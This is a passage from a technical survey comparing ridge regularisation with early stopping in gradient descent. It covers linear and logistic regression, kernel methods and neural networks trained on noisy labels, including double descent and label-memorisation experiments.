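|---|---|
| none | 66 |
| 4 | 31 |
| 3, 4 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −31 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 92 |

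The best λ fell steadily as more digits were removed, but rose above its starting value once digit 1 was removed too. Patil and colleagues suspect that removing the 1s weakened the alignment between the signal and the test inputs. With no digits missing, the best λ was positive, whereas Kobak and colleagues found about −80 with the same number of training images but twice as many random features, drawn with a different scale. The sign of the best penalty depends on the features as well as the data. Patil and colleagues note that most ridge software searches only positive values, so when a search picks the smallest λ available, the best value may be lower.

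## How early stopping works and how it compares with ridge

Gradient descent started from all-zero weights moves towards the smallest-norm exact fit, and early stopping selects one of the fits along the way. Strand analysed the idea in 1974 for ill-posed equations, and Morgan and Bourlard found it useful for neural networks in 1989. In linear regression, we can write a formula for each fit along the path and compare it with the ridge solution.

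### The filter after time t

Write η for the step size of gradient descent, and let t now stand for the number of steps multiplied by η. As the steps become smaller and more numerous, b follows a smooth path, the gradient flow, which obeys

db/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xb).

We can split this equation into the same directions as the ridge problem. Along a direction with squared singular value s, where the least-squares fit has the coefficient a, the current coefficient b obeys

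db/dt = s(a − b).

The gap between a and b therefore closes at a rate proportional to s. Starting from b = 0, the solution is

b = a(1 − e⁻ᵗˢ).

Under gradient flow started from zero, the coefficient in a direction with eigenvalue s reaches a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵗˢ of its least-squares value after time t. Where s = 0, the gradient is zero, so the coefficient stays at zero. After k gradient descent steps of size η, the fraction is 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ, which is close to 1 − e⁻ᵗˢ with t = ηk when ηs is small.

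The ridge filter is s/(s + λ). If we set λ = 1/t, the two filters compare as follows:

| Squared singular value s | Kept by early stopping | Kept by ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1λ | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| λ | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10λ | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

In weak directions, where s is far below λ, both methods keep about s/λ of the coefficient. In strong directions, both keep most of it, but ridge omits a fraction λ/(s + λ) and early stopping omits only e^(−s/λ). When s is ten times λ, ridge omits 9% of the coefficient, while early stopping omits about one part in 22,000.

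Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that the early-stopped fit is also the exact solution of a ridge problem, one with a different penalty for each direction:

s/(eᵗˢ − 1).

With λ = 1/t, this penalty is 0.95λ for a direction with s = 0.1λ, 0.58λ for s = λ and 0.00045λ for s = 10λ. The corresponding Gaussian prior gives a direction the variance σ²(eᵗˢ − 1)/s, which increases with s, so early stopping suits problems where we expect the largest coefficients in the directions where the inputs vary most.

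### How far apart the errors can be

Early stopping has the expected squared error

c²e⁻²ᵗˢ + σ²(1 − e⁻ᵗˢ)²/s

along a direction with true coefficient c. The first term is squared bias, which falls with time, and the second is variance, which rises. With λ = 1/t, early stopping keeps more of the fit than ridge in every direction, so it has less bias and more variance.

Early stopping keeps at most 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge keeps, and this maximum occurs when s is about 1.8λ. Variance grows with the square of the kept fraction, so the variance of early stopping is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times that of ridge. Since its bias is never larger, the same bound applies to its total error at λ = 1/t, for every t. Ali and colleagues give this argument, which assumes little beyond a linear model whose noise has equal variance across examples. The bound holds for any inputs X and any fixed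 β when we measure error in the coefficients or in predictions at the training inputs.

Prediction error on new inputs is harder to bound, because directions that are uncorrelated in the training data can be correlated in the new inputs. For this error, Ali and colleagues proved the factor 1.69 only on average over random signals β with no preferred direction, and said it was unclear whether it held for every β.

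For the same random signals, tuned ridge is at least as good as early stopping at any time, because it gives the posterior mean. The error of tuned early stopping is at most 1.2147 times that of tuned ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples, 1,000 features and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the ratio between the two minima was only 1.0036. Along the path with λ = 1/t, the ratio peaked at 1.2164. Matching fits by norm instead kept it at or below 1.0050, which no theory yet explains.

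The example with 500 isotropic features, where the best ridge penalty is 125, gives a similar picture. For large n and d the excess risks are:

| Examples n | No stopping | Stop at t = 1/125 | Stop at the best t | Ridge, λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.750 | 0.658 | 0.645 | 0.640 |
| 500 | no finite limit | 0.415 | 0.400 | 0.390 |
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.201 | 0.182 | 0.175 |

Early stopping removes the peak at n = d almost as well as the penalty does. Gradient descent moves most slowly in the directions with small singular values, which cause the peak, so at a sensible stopping time it has hardly begun to fit them. The best stopping time here is a little over half of 1/125. The rule λ = 1/t matches the two filters in the weak directions, but it does not convert the best λ into the best t.

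### Adding a penalty to gradient descent

Why can't early stopping quite match tuned ridge on this kind of problem? Let m be the fraction of the least-squares coefficient that a method leaves out along one direction. If the signal favours no direction, the expected squared error there is

σ²/(s + λ*) + c²(1 + λ*/s)(m − λ*/(s + λ*))²,

where λ* is the best ridge penalty and c² the expected squared coefficient. The error is lowest when m = λ*/(s + λ*), which is exactly what tuned ridge leaves out. For early stopping to match it, e⁻ᵗˢ would have to equal λ*/(s + λ*), so the ideal time for a direction is ln(1 + s/λ*)/s. That is nearly 1/λ* for a very weak direction, 0.69/λ* when s = λ* and 0.24/λ* when s = 10λ*. A single stopping time is too late for the strong directions and too early for the weak ones.

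Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Regularization for High-Dimensional Gradient Descent*, prove that ordinary gradient descent with finite steps cannot match the error of tuned ridge at any stopping time, except in trivial cases such as data with only one distinct nonzero s.

They then run gradient descent on the ridge objective itself. The fraction m left out along each direction starts at 1 and falls towards λ/(s + λ). If λ is at least λ*, this limit is no lower than the ideal fraction, so m never falls below the ideal and the error decreases at every step in every direction. If λ is below λ*, m can fall below the ideal and the error can start to rise, so stopping early becomes useful. At λ = λ*, the error tends to that of tuned ridge, so stopping early only saves computing time.

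The proof requires a step size of at most 1/(s + λ) for the largest s. The method still converges with steps up to twice that size, but the guarantee then covers only every second step. Lolas had proved the corresponding result for gradient flow in 2020.

In the 1,000-example case, unpenalised gradient descent with a step size of one over the largest s reaches its lowest excess risk, about 0.183, after 11 steps, and then the risk rises. With λ = 125 and a similar step size, the excess risk falls below 0.183 at the thirteenth step and is within 0.001 of the tuned ridge value, 0.175, after 30. Each step takes on the order of nd operations. Solving the ridge equations directly takes about min(n, d) times as many operations as one step, so on large data 30 steps need far less computation than an exact solution.

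Stark and Steinberger conclude that explicit regularisation can be nearly efficient where early stopping cannot. This is correct for their setting, but using early stopping alone loses only 4% in this example and less in the simulation of Ali and colleagues. Stark and Steinberger also assume a signal that favours no direction, and note that both their results fail if β points along the strongest direction of the data.

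Even when tuned ridge is the best possible method, ridge may do worse than early stopping if we can try only a few settings. Richards, Dobriban and Rebeschini (2022), in *Comparing Classes of Estimators*, compared the first k steps of gradient descent with k evenly spaced ridge penalties, and measured how much worse the best candidate in each group was than tuned ridge. If the eigenvalues of the data fall slowly, as i⁻ᵅ with α below 1, and there is little noise, this gap can be smaller for gradient descent by an arbitrarily large factor. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, the gap is smaller for ridge, again by an arbitrarily large factor.

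Spacing is part of the reason. Under λ = 1/t, successive steps of gradient descent correspond to penalties in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These are closest together near zero, where the best penalty lies when there is little noise, while evenly spaced penalties are sparse there. The factors may be large partly because both shortfalls are tiny, so this is more a warning about the choice of grid than a reason to prefer one method.

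### When the signal lies in the strong directions

The comparison changes once the strong directions carry most of the signal. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the data have one strong direction with s = 1,000 and a true coefficient of 1, and 100 weak directions with s = 10 and no signal. Let the test inputs be the same as the training inputs, with fresh noise in the labels. The total squared prediction error beyond the noise is then:

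| Method | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Least squares on all directions | 101 |
| Ridge at its best penalty, λ ≈ 51 | 5.9 |
| Early stopping at its best time, t ≈ 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Least squares on the strong direction only | 1 |

Ridge needs a large λ to suppress noise in the weak directions, but the same λ also shrinks the strong coefficient. At λ = 51, ridge removes 5% of the strong coefficient, which adds 2.4 to the error. It also keeps 16% of the fit in each weak direction, which adds another 2.7. Early stopping removes less than 1% of the strong coefficient and keeps only 5% of the fit in each weak direction.

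Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) prove in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that this advantage is one-sided. For every λ ≥ 0, gradient descent has a stopping time at which its excess risk is at most a constant times that of ridge. The constant depends only on how heavy the tails of the features are and on an upper bound for the signal-to-noise ratio (the variance of the signal in the labels divided by σ²), not on n, d, the feature variances or the direction of β. The theorem assumes that the labels are a linear function of the features plus noise, and that the features are linear mixtures of independent variables without heavy tails.

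The proof uses Tsigler and Bartlett's effective penalty for ridge. Wu and colleagues show that gradient descent satisfies the same upper bound with 1/t in place of λ. The weak directions therefore add the same implicit ridge to both methods. If the ridge fit has so much variance that it learns nothing useful, the matching stopping time is t = 0.

The advantage can also grow with the amount of data. Let the i-th feature have variance i⁻ᵃ and contribute i⁻ᵇ to the variance of the labels, as in the power laws used earlier, with noise in the labels. For large n, the best worst-case excess risk that any method can achieve over problems of this kind falls as

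n^(−(b−1)/b).

Optimally stopped gradient descent attains this rate for every b above 1, but tuned ridge attains it only when b is at most 1 + 2a. For larger b, ridge's worst-case error falls no faster than n^(−2a/(1+2a)), no matter how much of the signal lies in the strong directions.

The cause is the fraction λ/(s + λ) that ridge omits. For strong directions this is about λ/s, so the squared bias falls only as λ². The fraction e⁻ᵗˢ that early stopping omits falls exponentially in s and soon drops below any power of 1/s.

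Statisticians call ridge's limit the saturation effect. According to *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024), researchers first observed it in inverse problems, where Neubauer studied it in 1997, and later in machine learning. It was proved for kernel ridge regression only recently. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) extends the theory to inputs whose dimension grows with the sample size. In that setting the effect begins at half the smoothness required in a fixed dimension, and early-stopped gradient flow still attains the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. An experiment in *Optimal Confidence Band for Kernel Gradient Flow Estimator* (2026) used a very smooth target function and λ = 1/t, and the largest error over the inputs was smaller for gradient flow than for kernel ridge.

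Gradient descent's excess risk falls faster than ridge's by a power of n, but the exponents are close. For a = 1.5 and b = 7, gradient descent's excess risk falls as n^(−0.857) and ridge's as n^(−0.75). If the constants were equal, gradient descent's excess risk would be about 4.4 times smaller at a million examples. The gap between the exponents is always below 1/(1 + 2a), so it is less than one third for any a above 1.

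### Why this does not contradict the optimality of ridge

The results of Wu and colleagues are consistent with the optimality of tuned ridge under an equal-variance Gaussian prior, for two reasons.

Ridge with a single λ is the posterior mean only if the Gaussian prior favours no direction. Equal coefficients correspond to b = a in the power laws, far below the point b = 1 + 2a at which ridge starts to lose. Beyond that point the squared coefficients fall faster than i^(−(1+a)), so almost the whole signal sits in a few strong directions. A Gaussian prior matched to such a signal would penalise those directions less, which a single λ cannot do.

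The other reason is that a theorem about constant factors cannot rank methods that differ by a constant factor. Under the equal-variance prior, tuned ridge may be better than tuned early stopping by up to 21% at every sample size, and gradient descent would still be "never worse by more than a constant". The constant factor in Wu and colleagues' result can also be larger than 1.69. On a problem of moderate size, the signal's direction and the noise level determine which method does better, and the difference may be too small to matter.

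The theorem also doesn't cover negative penalties. Wu and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent would keep its advantage over ridge with a negative penalty if it could take larger steps, with η between 1/s and 2/s for the largest s. This might work because the filter 1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ exceeds one when ηs is between 1 and 2 and k is odd. Like a negative λ, such a step size can enlarge the fit beyond least squares, but it does so in the strongest directions, whereas a negative λ enlarges the weakest ones most.

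### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

Early stopping can also be compared with one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each training example once. Wu and colleagues compare full-batch gradient descent with a one-pass stochastic version whose step size halves at regular intervals, and find that neither method is always better.

Their hard case for full-batch gradient descent has one strong feature with variance n^(−0.9) and coefficient n^0.45, so it contributes a variance of 1 to the labels. It also has at least n² weak features that carry no signal and whose variances add up to about 1. Gradient descent has an excess risk of at least order n^(−0.2) at every stopping time, while the excess risk of one-pass stochastic gradient descent falls as (log n)/n. This holds even without label noise.

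The implicit ridge explains the loss. The weak features act as a ridge penalty of about 1, and the strong direction has s of about n^0.1, so the smallest-norm exact fit omits roughly 1/(1 + n^0.1) of the strong coefficient. The square of this fraction is about n^(−0.2). With a million examples, n^0.1 is only about 4, and the fit omits about 20% of the coefficient. Gradient descent converges to this fit, so longer training cannot recover the rest.

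One-pass training avoids the implicit ridge because it never returns to an example. Full-batch gradient descent uses each training example's weak features to fit that example's label, which leaves less of the label for the strong feature to fit. In one pass, the next example's weak features are almost unrelated to those of earlier examples, so the model's error on it comes almost entirely from the strong coefficient, which each update keeps correcting.

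This separation is mostly of theoretical interest. One pass with the theorem's step sizes multiplies the squared error in the strong coefficient by roughly exp(−n^0.1/ln n). By that estimate, one-pass training overtakes the smallest-norm exact fit only at around 10³⁰ examples. The example does show that reusing data can reduce accuracy even when the labels contain no noise.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent can do worse than early-stopped gradient descent because it makes only n updates, which may be too few to learn signal in weak directions. In the power-law problems, its rate is the best possible, up to logarithms, when b is at least a. When b is below a, its worst-case excess risk falls no faster than about n^(−(b−1)/a). For a = 2 and b = 1.5, that is n^(−0.25), compared with n^(−0.33) for early-stopped gradient descent, which can take as many steps as it needs.

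Wu and colleagues also identify a large class of problems where gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than the one-pass method. The feature variances must fall quickly, without a sudden drop followed by a long flat tail. More exactly, for any threshold, the total variance of the features below it, divided by the threshold, must be at most a constant times the number of features above it. Variances that fall exponentially or as i⁻ᵃ with a above 1 satisfy this condition. Variances of the form 1/(i log²(i + 1)), which make overfitting benign, don't satisfy it, and neither does the hard case above. Early stopping can't undo the shrinkage that such a long tail causes.

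Training for several passes over the data, one example at a time in a fixed order, includes both methods as special cases. Stopping after the first pass gives the one-pass method, and taking very small steps over many passes gives gradient flow. Tuned multi-pass training is therefore at least as good as either, but whether it can do better than both is an open question.

### Classification without a finite exact fit

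Early stopping matters more in logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes. The labels y are +1 or −1, and the model gives an input x the probability 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀb)) of being in the positive class. Training minimises the sum of log(1 + e^(−y·xᵀb)) over the examples.

If the n training inputs are linearly independent, which requires d to be at least n, some b predicts every training label, including any wrong ones. Doubling such a b makes every prediction more confident and lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum. Unlike in linear regression, gradient descent therefore has no endpoint. The length of b grows without limit, while its direction approaches that of the classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training examples.

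Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study normally distributed inputs whose labels follow a logistic model, so even the best classifier makes errors. They prove that, as the number of training examples n grows, gradient descent with a suitable stopping time approaches the lowest possible logistic loss on new examples, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones. This holds whenever the signal xᵀβ has finite variance, even with infinitely many features.

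If training never stops, the logistic loss on new examples grows without bound, because a fixed share of them falls on the wrong side of the boundary and the loss on each of these grows in proportion to the length of b. The predicted probabilities go to 0 or 1, although the true ones do not. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the logistic loss and the error rate on new examples fell early in training and rose again as gradient descent approached interpolation.

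Wu and colleagues show that the largest-margin direction can be very inefficient, even though the error rate depends only on the direction of b. They take problems where the signal uses few features and the number of features is a moderate multiple of n ln n. In these problems, every classifier that fits all the training labels, whether or not gradient descent found it, has an error rate above the lowest possible by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n). Halving this lower bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion.

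Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples. When the i-th feature has variance i⁻² and the signal is concentrated in the high-variance directions, the excess logistic loss falls about as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of examples. The excess error rate is at most √2 times the square root of this loss, so eight times as much data is enough to halve the bound.

These guarantees assume that training stops when the training loss first drops to that of the true coefficients, or of a part of them. Nobody knows those coefficients in advance, so the results show that a good stopping time exists but not how to find it. They also don't rule out good interpolating classifiers on other data. Earlier papers had proved that the largest-margin classifier overfits benignly under various conditions, usually with a very long tail of weak features.

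*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) extends the comparison to data drawn from two normal distributions, one for each class, with a random fraction of the labels flipped. The logistic model then does not match the true probabilities, but the excess classification error of early-stopped gradient descent still falls at the best possible rate. If the variances fall as i⁻², the excess error falls as n^(−2/3). If they fall exponentially, it falls as (log n)/n. When d is about n log n, every interpolating linear classifier has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/log n, even if the signal is not sparse. In simulations with 972 examples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the error again fell and then rose during training.

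### Stopped and penalised paths for other losses

The exact filter is unavailable for the logistic loss, because the curvature of the loss changes as b moves. A weaker form of the rule λ = 1/t survives. Let f be any smooth convex loss, and let u minimise f plus (λ/2)‖u‖², with λ = 1/t. Gradient descent from zero with small enough steps satisfies

f(b) − f(z) ≤ (‖z‖² − ‖b − z‖²)/(2t)

for every comparison point z. Take z to be u. Because u minimises the penalised loss, f(b) − f(u) is also at least (λ/2)(‖u‖² − ‖b‖² + ‖b − u‖²). Combining the two inequalities gives

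‖b − u‖ ≤ ‖b‖/√2.

The angle between the stopped weights b and the penalised weights u is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the length of b is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u. Wu and colleagues proved these bounds for every t. They are looser than the bounds for linear regression, where each coefficient of the stopped fit is between 1 and 1.2985 times the ridge coefficient at λ = 1/t.

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, build a general method on the first of these inequalities. With a penalty of λ‖b‖² and λ = 1/t, they show that the penalised loss of the stopped weights at λ/4 is no higher than the lowest penalised loss at λ. From this they derive error bounds for early stopping that match the known bounds for ridge in linear, logistic and similar models. Wegel, Kur and Rebeschini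 (2026), in *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression*, obtain comparable results for mirror descent, a version of gradient descent that measures distance differently and so can act like constraints other than ridge.

The logistic guarantees for early stopping carry over to the penalised classifier with little change, so either method would avoid the unbounded loss. In linear regression, early stopping can be better than a penalty by a power of n, but it is unknown whether this is also true in logistic regression.

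Late in training, the two logistic paths both grow without limit and end up pointing in the same direction, but they can still move apart. If the training examples nearest the boundary span all the others, the distance between the paths tends to zero with a suitable choice of λ for each t. Wu and colleagues give a dataset of two examples, both in the positive class, on which the distance grows without limit whatever λ one chooses for each t. It grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of ‖b‖, which is an extremely slow rate.

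## Early stopping in neural networks trained on noisy labels

Early stopping helps in linear regression because gradient descent fits the weak directions last. Neural networks' features change during training, so they have no fixed set of directions, but they seem to learn in a similar order. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can fit completely random labels. Arpit and co-authors then reported in 2017 that networks often learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. On this account, test error is lowest after the network has learned the shared patterns and before it has fitted the wrong labels.

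A small linear example shows why gradient descent learns the true classes before it fits the wrong labels. Suppose that each of 100 training inputs is the sum of two vectors of length 1. The first is the same for every example, except that it is multiplied by the true class, +1 or −1. The second belongs to that example alone and is at right angles to all the other vectors. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 labels are flipped. XXᵀ has one eigenvalue of 101, for the shared pattern, and 99 eigenvalues of 1, for the individual examples, so gradient flow from zero learns the pattern about 100 times faster than it learns individual labels. It has almost finished learning the pattern at t = 0.05, and until about t = 0.47 it assigns all the training examples to their true classes, including the 20 with flipped labels. After that, it reproduces the wrong labels.

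Memorising the flipped labels does no harm in this example. If the individual part of a new input is also at right angles to the rest, the prediction depends only on the shared part, and fitting the flipped labels doesn't change that. So the order of learning alone is not enough to make early stopping useful. Test error rises late in training only if the weights that store individual labels also affect predictions on new inputs.

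### Test error that falls twice during training

When networks train on noisy labels, test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues reported this in 2019 and conjectured that longer training raises a model's effective complexity, much as adding parameters does. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020), Heckel and Yilmaz instead proposed that parts of the model learn at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that the sum of these curves can have two minima.

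They worked this out for linear regression with independent features and many more examples than features. A feature with variance v and true coefficient c adds

vc²e^(−2tnv) + (σ²/n)(1 − e^(−tnv))²

to the excess risk at time t. This is the squared bias plus variance from the previous section, with s close to nv, multiplied by v. A feature with a larger variance reaches its minimum sooner.

Heckel and Yilmaz use the example of a strong feature with variance 1 and coefficient 1.5, and a weak feature with variance 0.0225 and coefficient 10. Each contributes the same amount, 2.25, to the variance of the labels. If the noise is strong, with σ²/n = 2, the formula gives:

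| Time, as tn | Error from the strong feature | Error from the weak feature | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.89 | 3.82 |
| 33 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| no stopping | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At tn = 4, the model has already fitted the noise along the strong feature but has hardly begun to learn the weak one. The model has far fewer parameters than examples, so this hump is unrelated to the interpolation threshold.

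Giving each feature its own step size avoids the problem from the previous section, where a single stopping time was too late for strong directions and too early for weak ones. If the weak feature's step size is 44 times as large, both curves reach their minimum at about tn = 0.75, where the excess risk is 2.12, well below either minimum in the table.

Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same idea on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, they measured how sensitive the predictions were to each layer's weights at the start of training. The directions of greatest sensitivity were mostly in the last layer, which suggests that it learns faster than the others. When they reduced the last layer's step size, the hump disappeared and the lowest test error fell. Reducing the step sizes in the later half of the layers had a similar effect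 in ResNet-18, a deeper network.

Heckel and Yilmaz derive their explanation by calculation for linear regression, but their evidence for networks is less direct. Their theorem for two-layer networks gives an upper bound on test error made up of many U-shaped terms, and it requires a width that grows at least as fast as the tenth power of n. The experiments support the explanation but don't rule out the complexity conjecture, since changing one layer's step size also changes how quickly the whole network becomes able to fit noise. They do give one argument against the conjecture, which is that variance in the convolutional network kept rising during training, whereas variance typically rises and then falls as model size increases.

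### The same hump over the penalty strength

A ridge penalty can also cause double descent. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, showed that each feature again has its own U-shaped risk curve as a function of λ. With the two features above, the excess risk falls to 3.19 as λ decreases to 0.7n, rises to 3.29 at 0.2n, falls to 2.98 at 0.025n and ends at 4 with no penalty. The hump is lower than the one over training time because the ridge filter changes more gradually.

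Separate penalties for the two features remove it. The best penalty for each is σ²/c², as for a single direction, which gives 0.89n for the strong feature and 0.02n for the weak one. With these penalties, the excess risk is 2.12, the same as with separate step sizes.

Yilmaz and Heckel found a hump in test error as the penalty strength varied, both in a five-layer network and in ResNet-18, when they trained them on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. They found a fainter hump in the five-layer network on CIFAR-100 without added noise. In the noisy cases, two penalty strengths gave similarly low test error, one close to the values people use in practice and the other much larger. A search over a narrow range of penalties could therefore find one minimum and miss the other.

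When Yilmaz and Heckel trained a two-layer network on data from a linear model, test error had a hump as a function of the penalty but not of training time. A larger penalty on the second layer removed the hump and lowered the minimum test error. In the five-layer network, combining weight decay with early stopping gave a much lower test error than either did alone, and no hump remained.

The usual analysis of wide networks, which replaces the network with a linear approximation around its starting weights, can't explain the hump in test error as the penalty varies. Yilmaz and Heckel point out that a penalty strong enough to have much effect moves the weights too far for the approximation to hold.

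### Cats, dogs and randomly labelled cars

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) found in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* that early stopping hardly matters for large, deep image classifiers, although the discussion above suggests that it should matter most when many labels are wrong.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment uses 7,000 images from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Nothing in a picture of a car predicts its label, so a network can learn the label only by memorising it. During training, they tracked the test error, which is the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassifies, and the memorisation error, which is the share of training cars whose assigned label it gets wrong.

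The networks compared had about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The simplest was a convolutional network with fixed random features and a trained output layer. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two residual networks with nominal depths of 16 and 28. These trained for 1,500 passes over the data with squared loss, without weight decay or data augmentation, and each curve averages about 30 runs.

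In the fixed-feature network and in the smaller or shallower networks, test error fell and then rose as the network memorised the cars. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after they had fitted the training label of every car, and early stopping brought no visible benefit.

The cars might be an easy case, since a network could memorise their labels without affecting what it has learned about cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 extra images of cats and dogs. With 10 or 100 parameters per image, the deeper networks again reached their lowest test error after memorising all the random labels. Their test error then rose less than that of the shallow networks, though the rise was still visible in some of them.

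They also varied the training method, using cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images and a falling learning rate. Five architectures of about 2.7 million parameters each memorised the cars and then kept a test error close to their best for up to 2,000 passes. A residual network did the same with training sets of 1,536 to 9,216 images and up to 80% random labels. The test error varied a good deal across these conditions, but it rose little late in training in any of them.

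When training ended, the networks classified every training image correctly, but their training loss was still above zero and slowly falling. They had therefore not interpolated the data in the strict sense, and the experiments don't show what an exact fit would do.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's results are also hard to reconcile with those of Heckel and Yilmaz, who saw ResNet-18's test error rise during training with a similar share of noisy labels. Heckel and Yilmaz used a task with ten classes rather than two. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová didn't vary the number of classes, so it is unclear whether that explains the difference.

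### A kernel with the right penalty built in

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then looked for a model in which they could prove that training to the end is best. The inputs have d dimensions and no preferred direction. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, and the rest are coin flips. They train a kernel method with squared loss by gradient flow, without a penalty. The kernel gives each pair of inputs a similarity f(u), where u is their inner product divided by d. The number of training examples n grows in proportion to d.

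When d is large, two different inputs have u close to zero, so their similarity is about f(0) + f′(0)u. An input compared with itself has u = 1 and similarity f(1). The matrix of similarities between training examples is therefore, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the errors,

f′(0) · XXᵀ/d + (f(1) − f(0) − f′(0)) · I.

The multiple of the identity is an implicit ridge, like the one that many weak features create. It lets the kernel fit every training label, including the coin flips, while on new inputs the fit behaves like ridge regression on the raw inputs with λ = rd, where

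r = (f(1) − f(0) − f′(0)) / f′(0).

The best time to stop depends on how r compares with a critical value,

r* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This is another form of the formula λ* = dσ²/‖β‖². The linear part of the rule explains a fraction (2/π)(1 − ε)² of the label variance, and the rest acts as noise. At r = r*, the implicit ridge equals the best penalty.

If r is below r*, the kernel shrinks too little, and test error falls and later rises, so early stopping helps. If r is above r*, test error falls until the end of training, but the kernel shrinks too much and the final error is not the lowest possible. At r = r*, the fully trained model fits every label exactly and has the lowest test error of any kernel of this kind at any stopping time.

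For n = 1.5d and 10% random labels, r* is 0.94, and their formulas give the following errors against the true rule:

| r | Test error at the end of training | Does early stopping help? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.9% | yes |
| 0.94 | 24.6% | no |
| 10 | 26.1% | no |

The value of r* depends only on the share of random labels, not on the number of examples or the starting weights. With 20% random labels, it is 1.45. The Gaussian kernel, which on these inputs is f(u) = e^(−κ(1−u)), reaches that value at about κ = 1.59. One should stop early if κ is smaller and train to the end if it is larger.

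The result resembles one by Stark and Steinberger, who showed that gradient descent on the ridge objective improves at every step once λ is at least λ*. Here the penalty comes from the kernel. Like the formula for λ*, the threshold holds for correlated inputs, as long as the rule does not favour any of their directions.

Tuned ridge does at least as well as early stopping for every kernel in this family. When r is below r*, an explicit penalty can supply the missing shrinkage, and the fit then has the same test error as the critical kernel. Early stopping always does slightly worse, as it does in linear regression when the signal favours no direction. In the example above, with starting weights of zero, the best error from early stopping is nearly the same for every r below 0.94. When r is above r*, the best non-negative penalty is zero. By the same algebra, a negative penalty would cancel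 the excess shrinkage.

Early stopping can also help very little. For a kernel with r = 1.89, it helps only if more than 26% of the labels are random, and the benefits that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mark on their chart range from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

They also tested kernels on the CIFAR-10 task. Test error rose late in training for some values of κ and hardly at all for others, but a kernel with little late rise did not necessarily have the lowest error.

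The model shows that early stopping isn't always useful when label noise is heavy, but it doesn't explain the deep networks. Its features are fixed, while the networks' features change during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say they have not established that networks learn features with the critical balance, and leave open how depth, size and training would produce it.

### Two-layer networks that get worse

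Two analyses from 2025 followed networks whose features do change, and in both of them fitting the noise raises test error.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, study a network with m hidden units. The labels depend on one direction of the inputs through a nonlinear function, plus noise. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, md, and the output weights start small. They find three phases:

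1. Over a time that doesn't depend on m, the network finds the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. Until the time is comparable to m, the training error falls slowly and the test error barely changes.
3. After that, the training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The hidden units turn away from the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

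Overfitting is long delayed because the output weights must grow to an average size of about √m to fit noise, which takes gradient flow a time of order m. Larger networks therefore overfit later if the number of examples per parameter stays the same. If the output weights are already that large at the start, the network skips much of the feature learning and predicts worse.

Most of this analysis approximates the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations. Its predictions matched simulations of real two-layer networks well. Montanari and Urbani also proved, without the approximation, that overfitting can't begin before a time that grows with m.

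*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang et al., 2025) analyses a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs have two patches, one containing a signal that gives the true class and the other containing random noise. A constant fraction of the training labels are flipped. In the first stage of training, the network learns the signal and classifies every training example by its true class, so its predictions disagree with all the flipped labels. Stopping at this point gives a very small test error. Every correctly labelled example then has a loss of at most log 2 and every mislabelled one a loss of at least log 2, so the loss separates the two groups.

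In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have small losses and contribute little to the gradient. The mislabelled examples dominate it, and the network fits many of them through their noise patches. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates, or at least 10% if 20% of the labels in each class are flipped.

This lower bound depends partly on how the test inputs are made. Han and colleagues give each test input a noise patch from a training example, with fresh noise added, to imitate misleading features such as backgrounds that recur in real pictures. A test input that reuses a mislabelled example's patch tends to get that example's wrong label. The theorem doesn't show that memorising would do the same harm if test inputs had entirely new noise.

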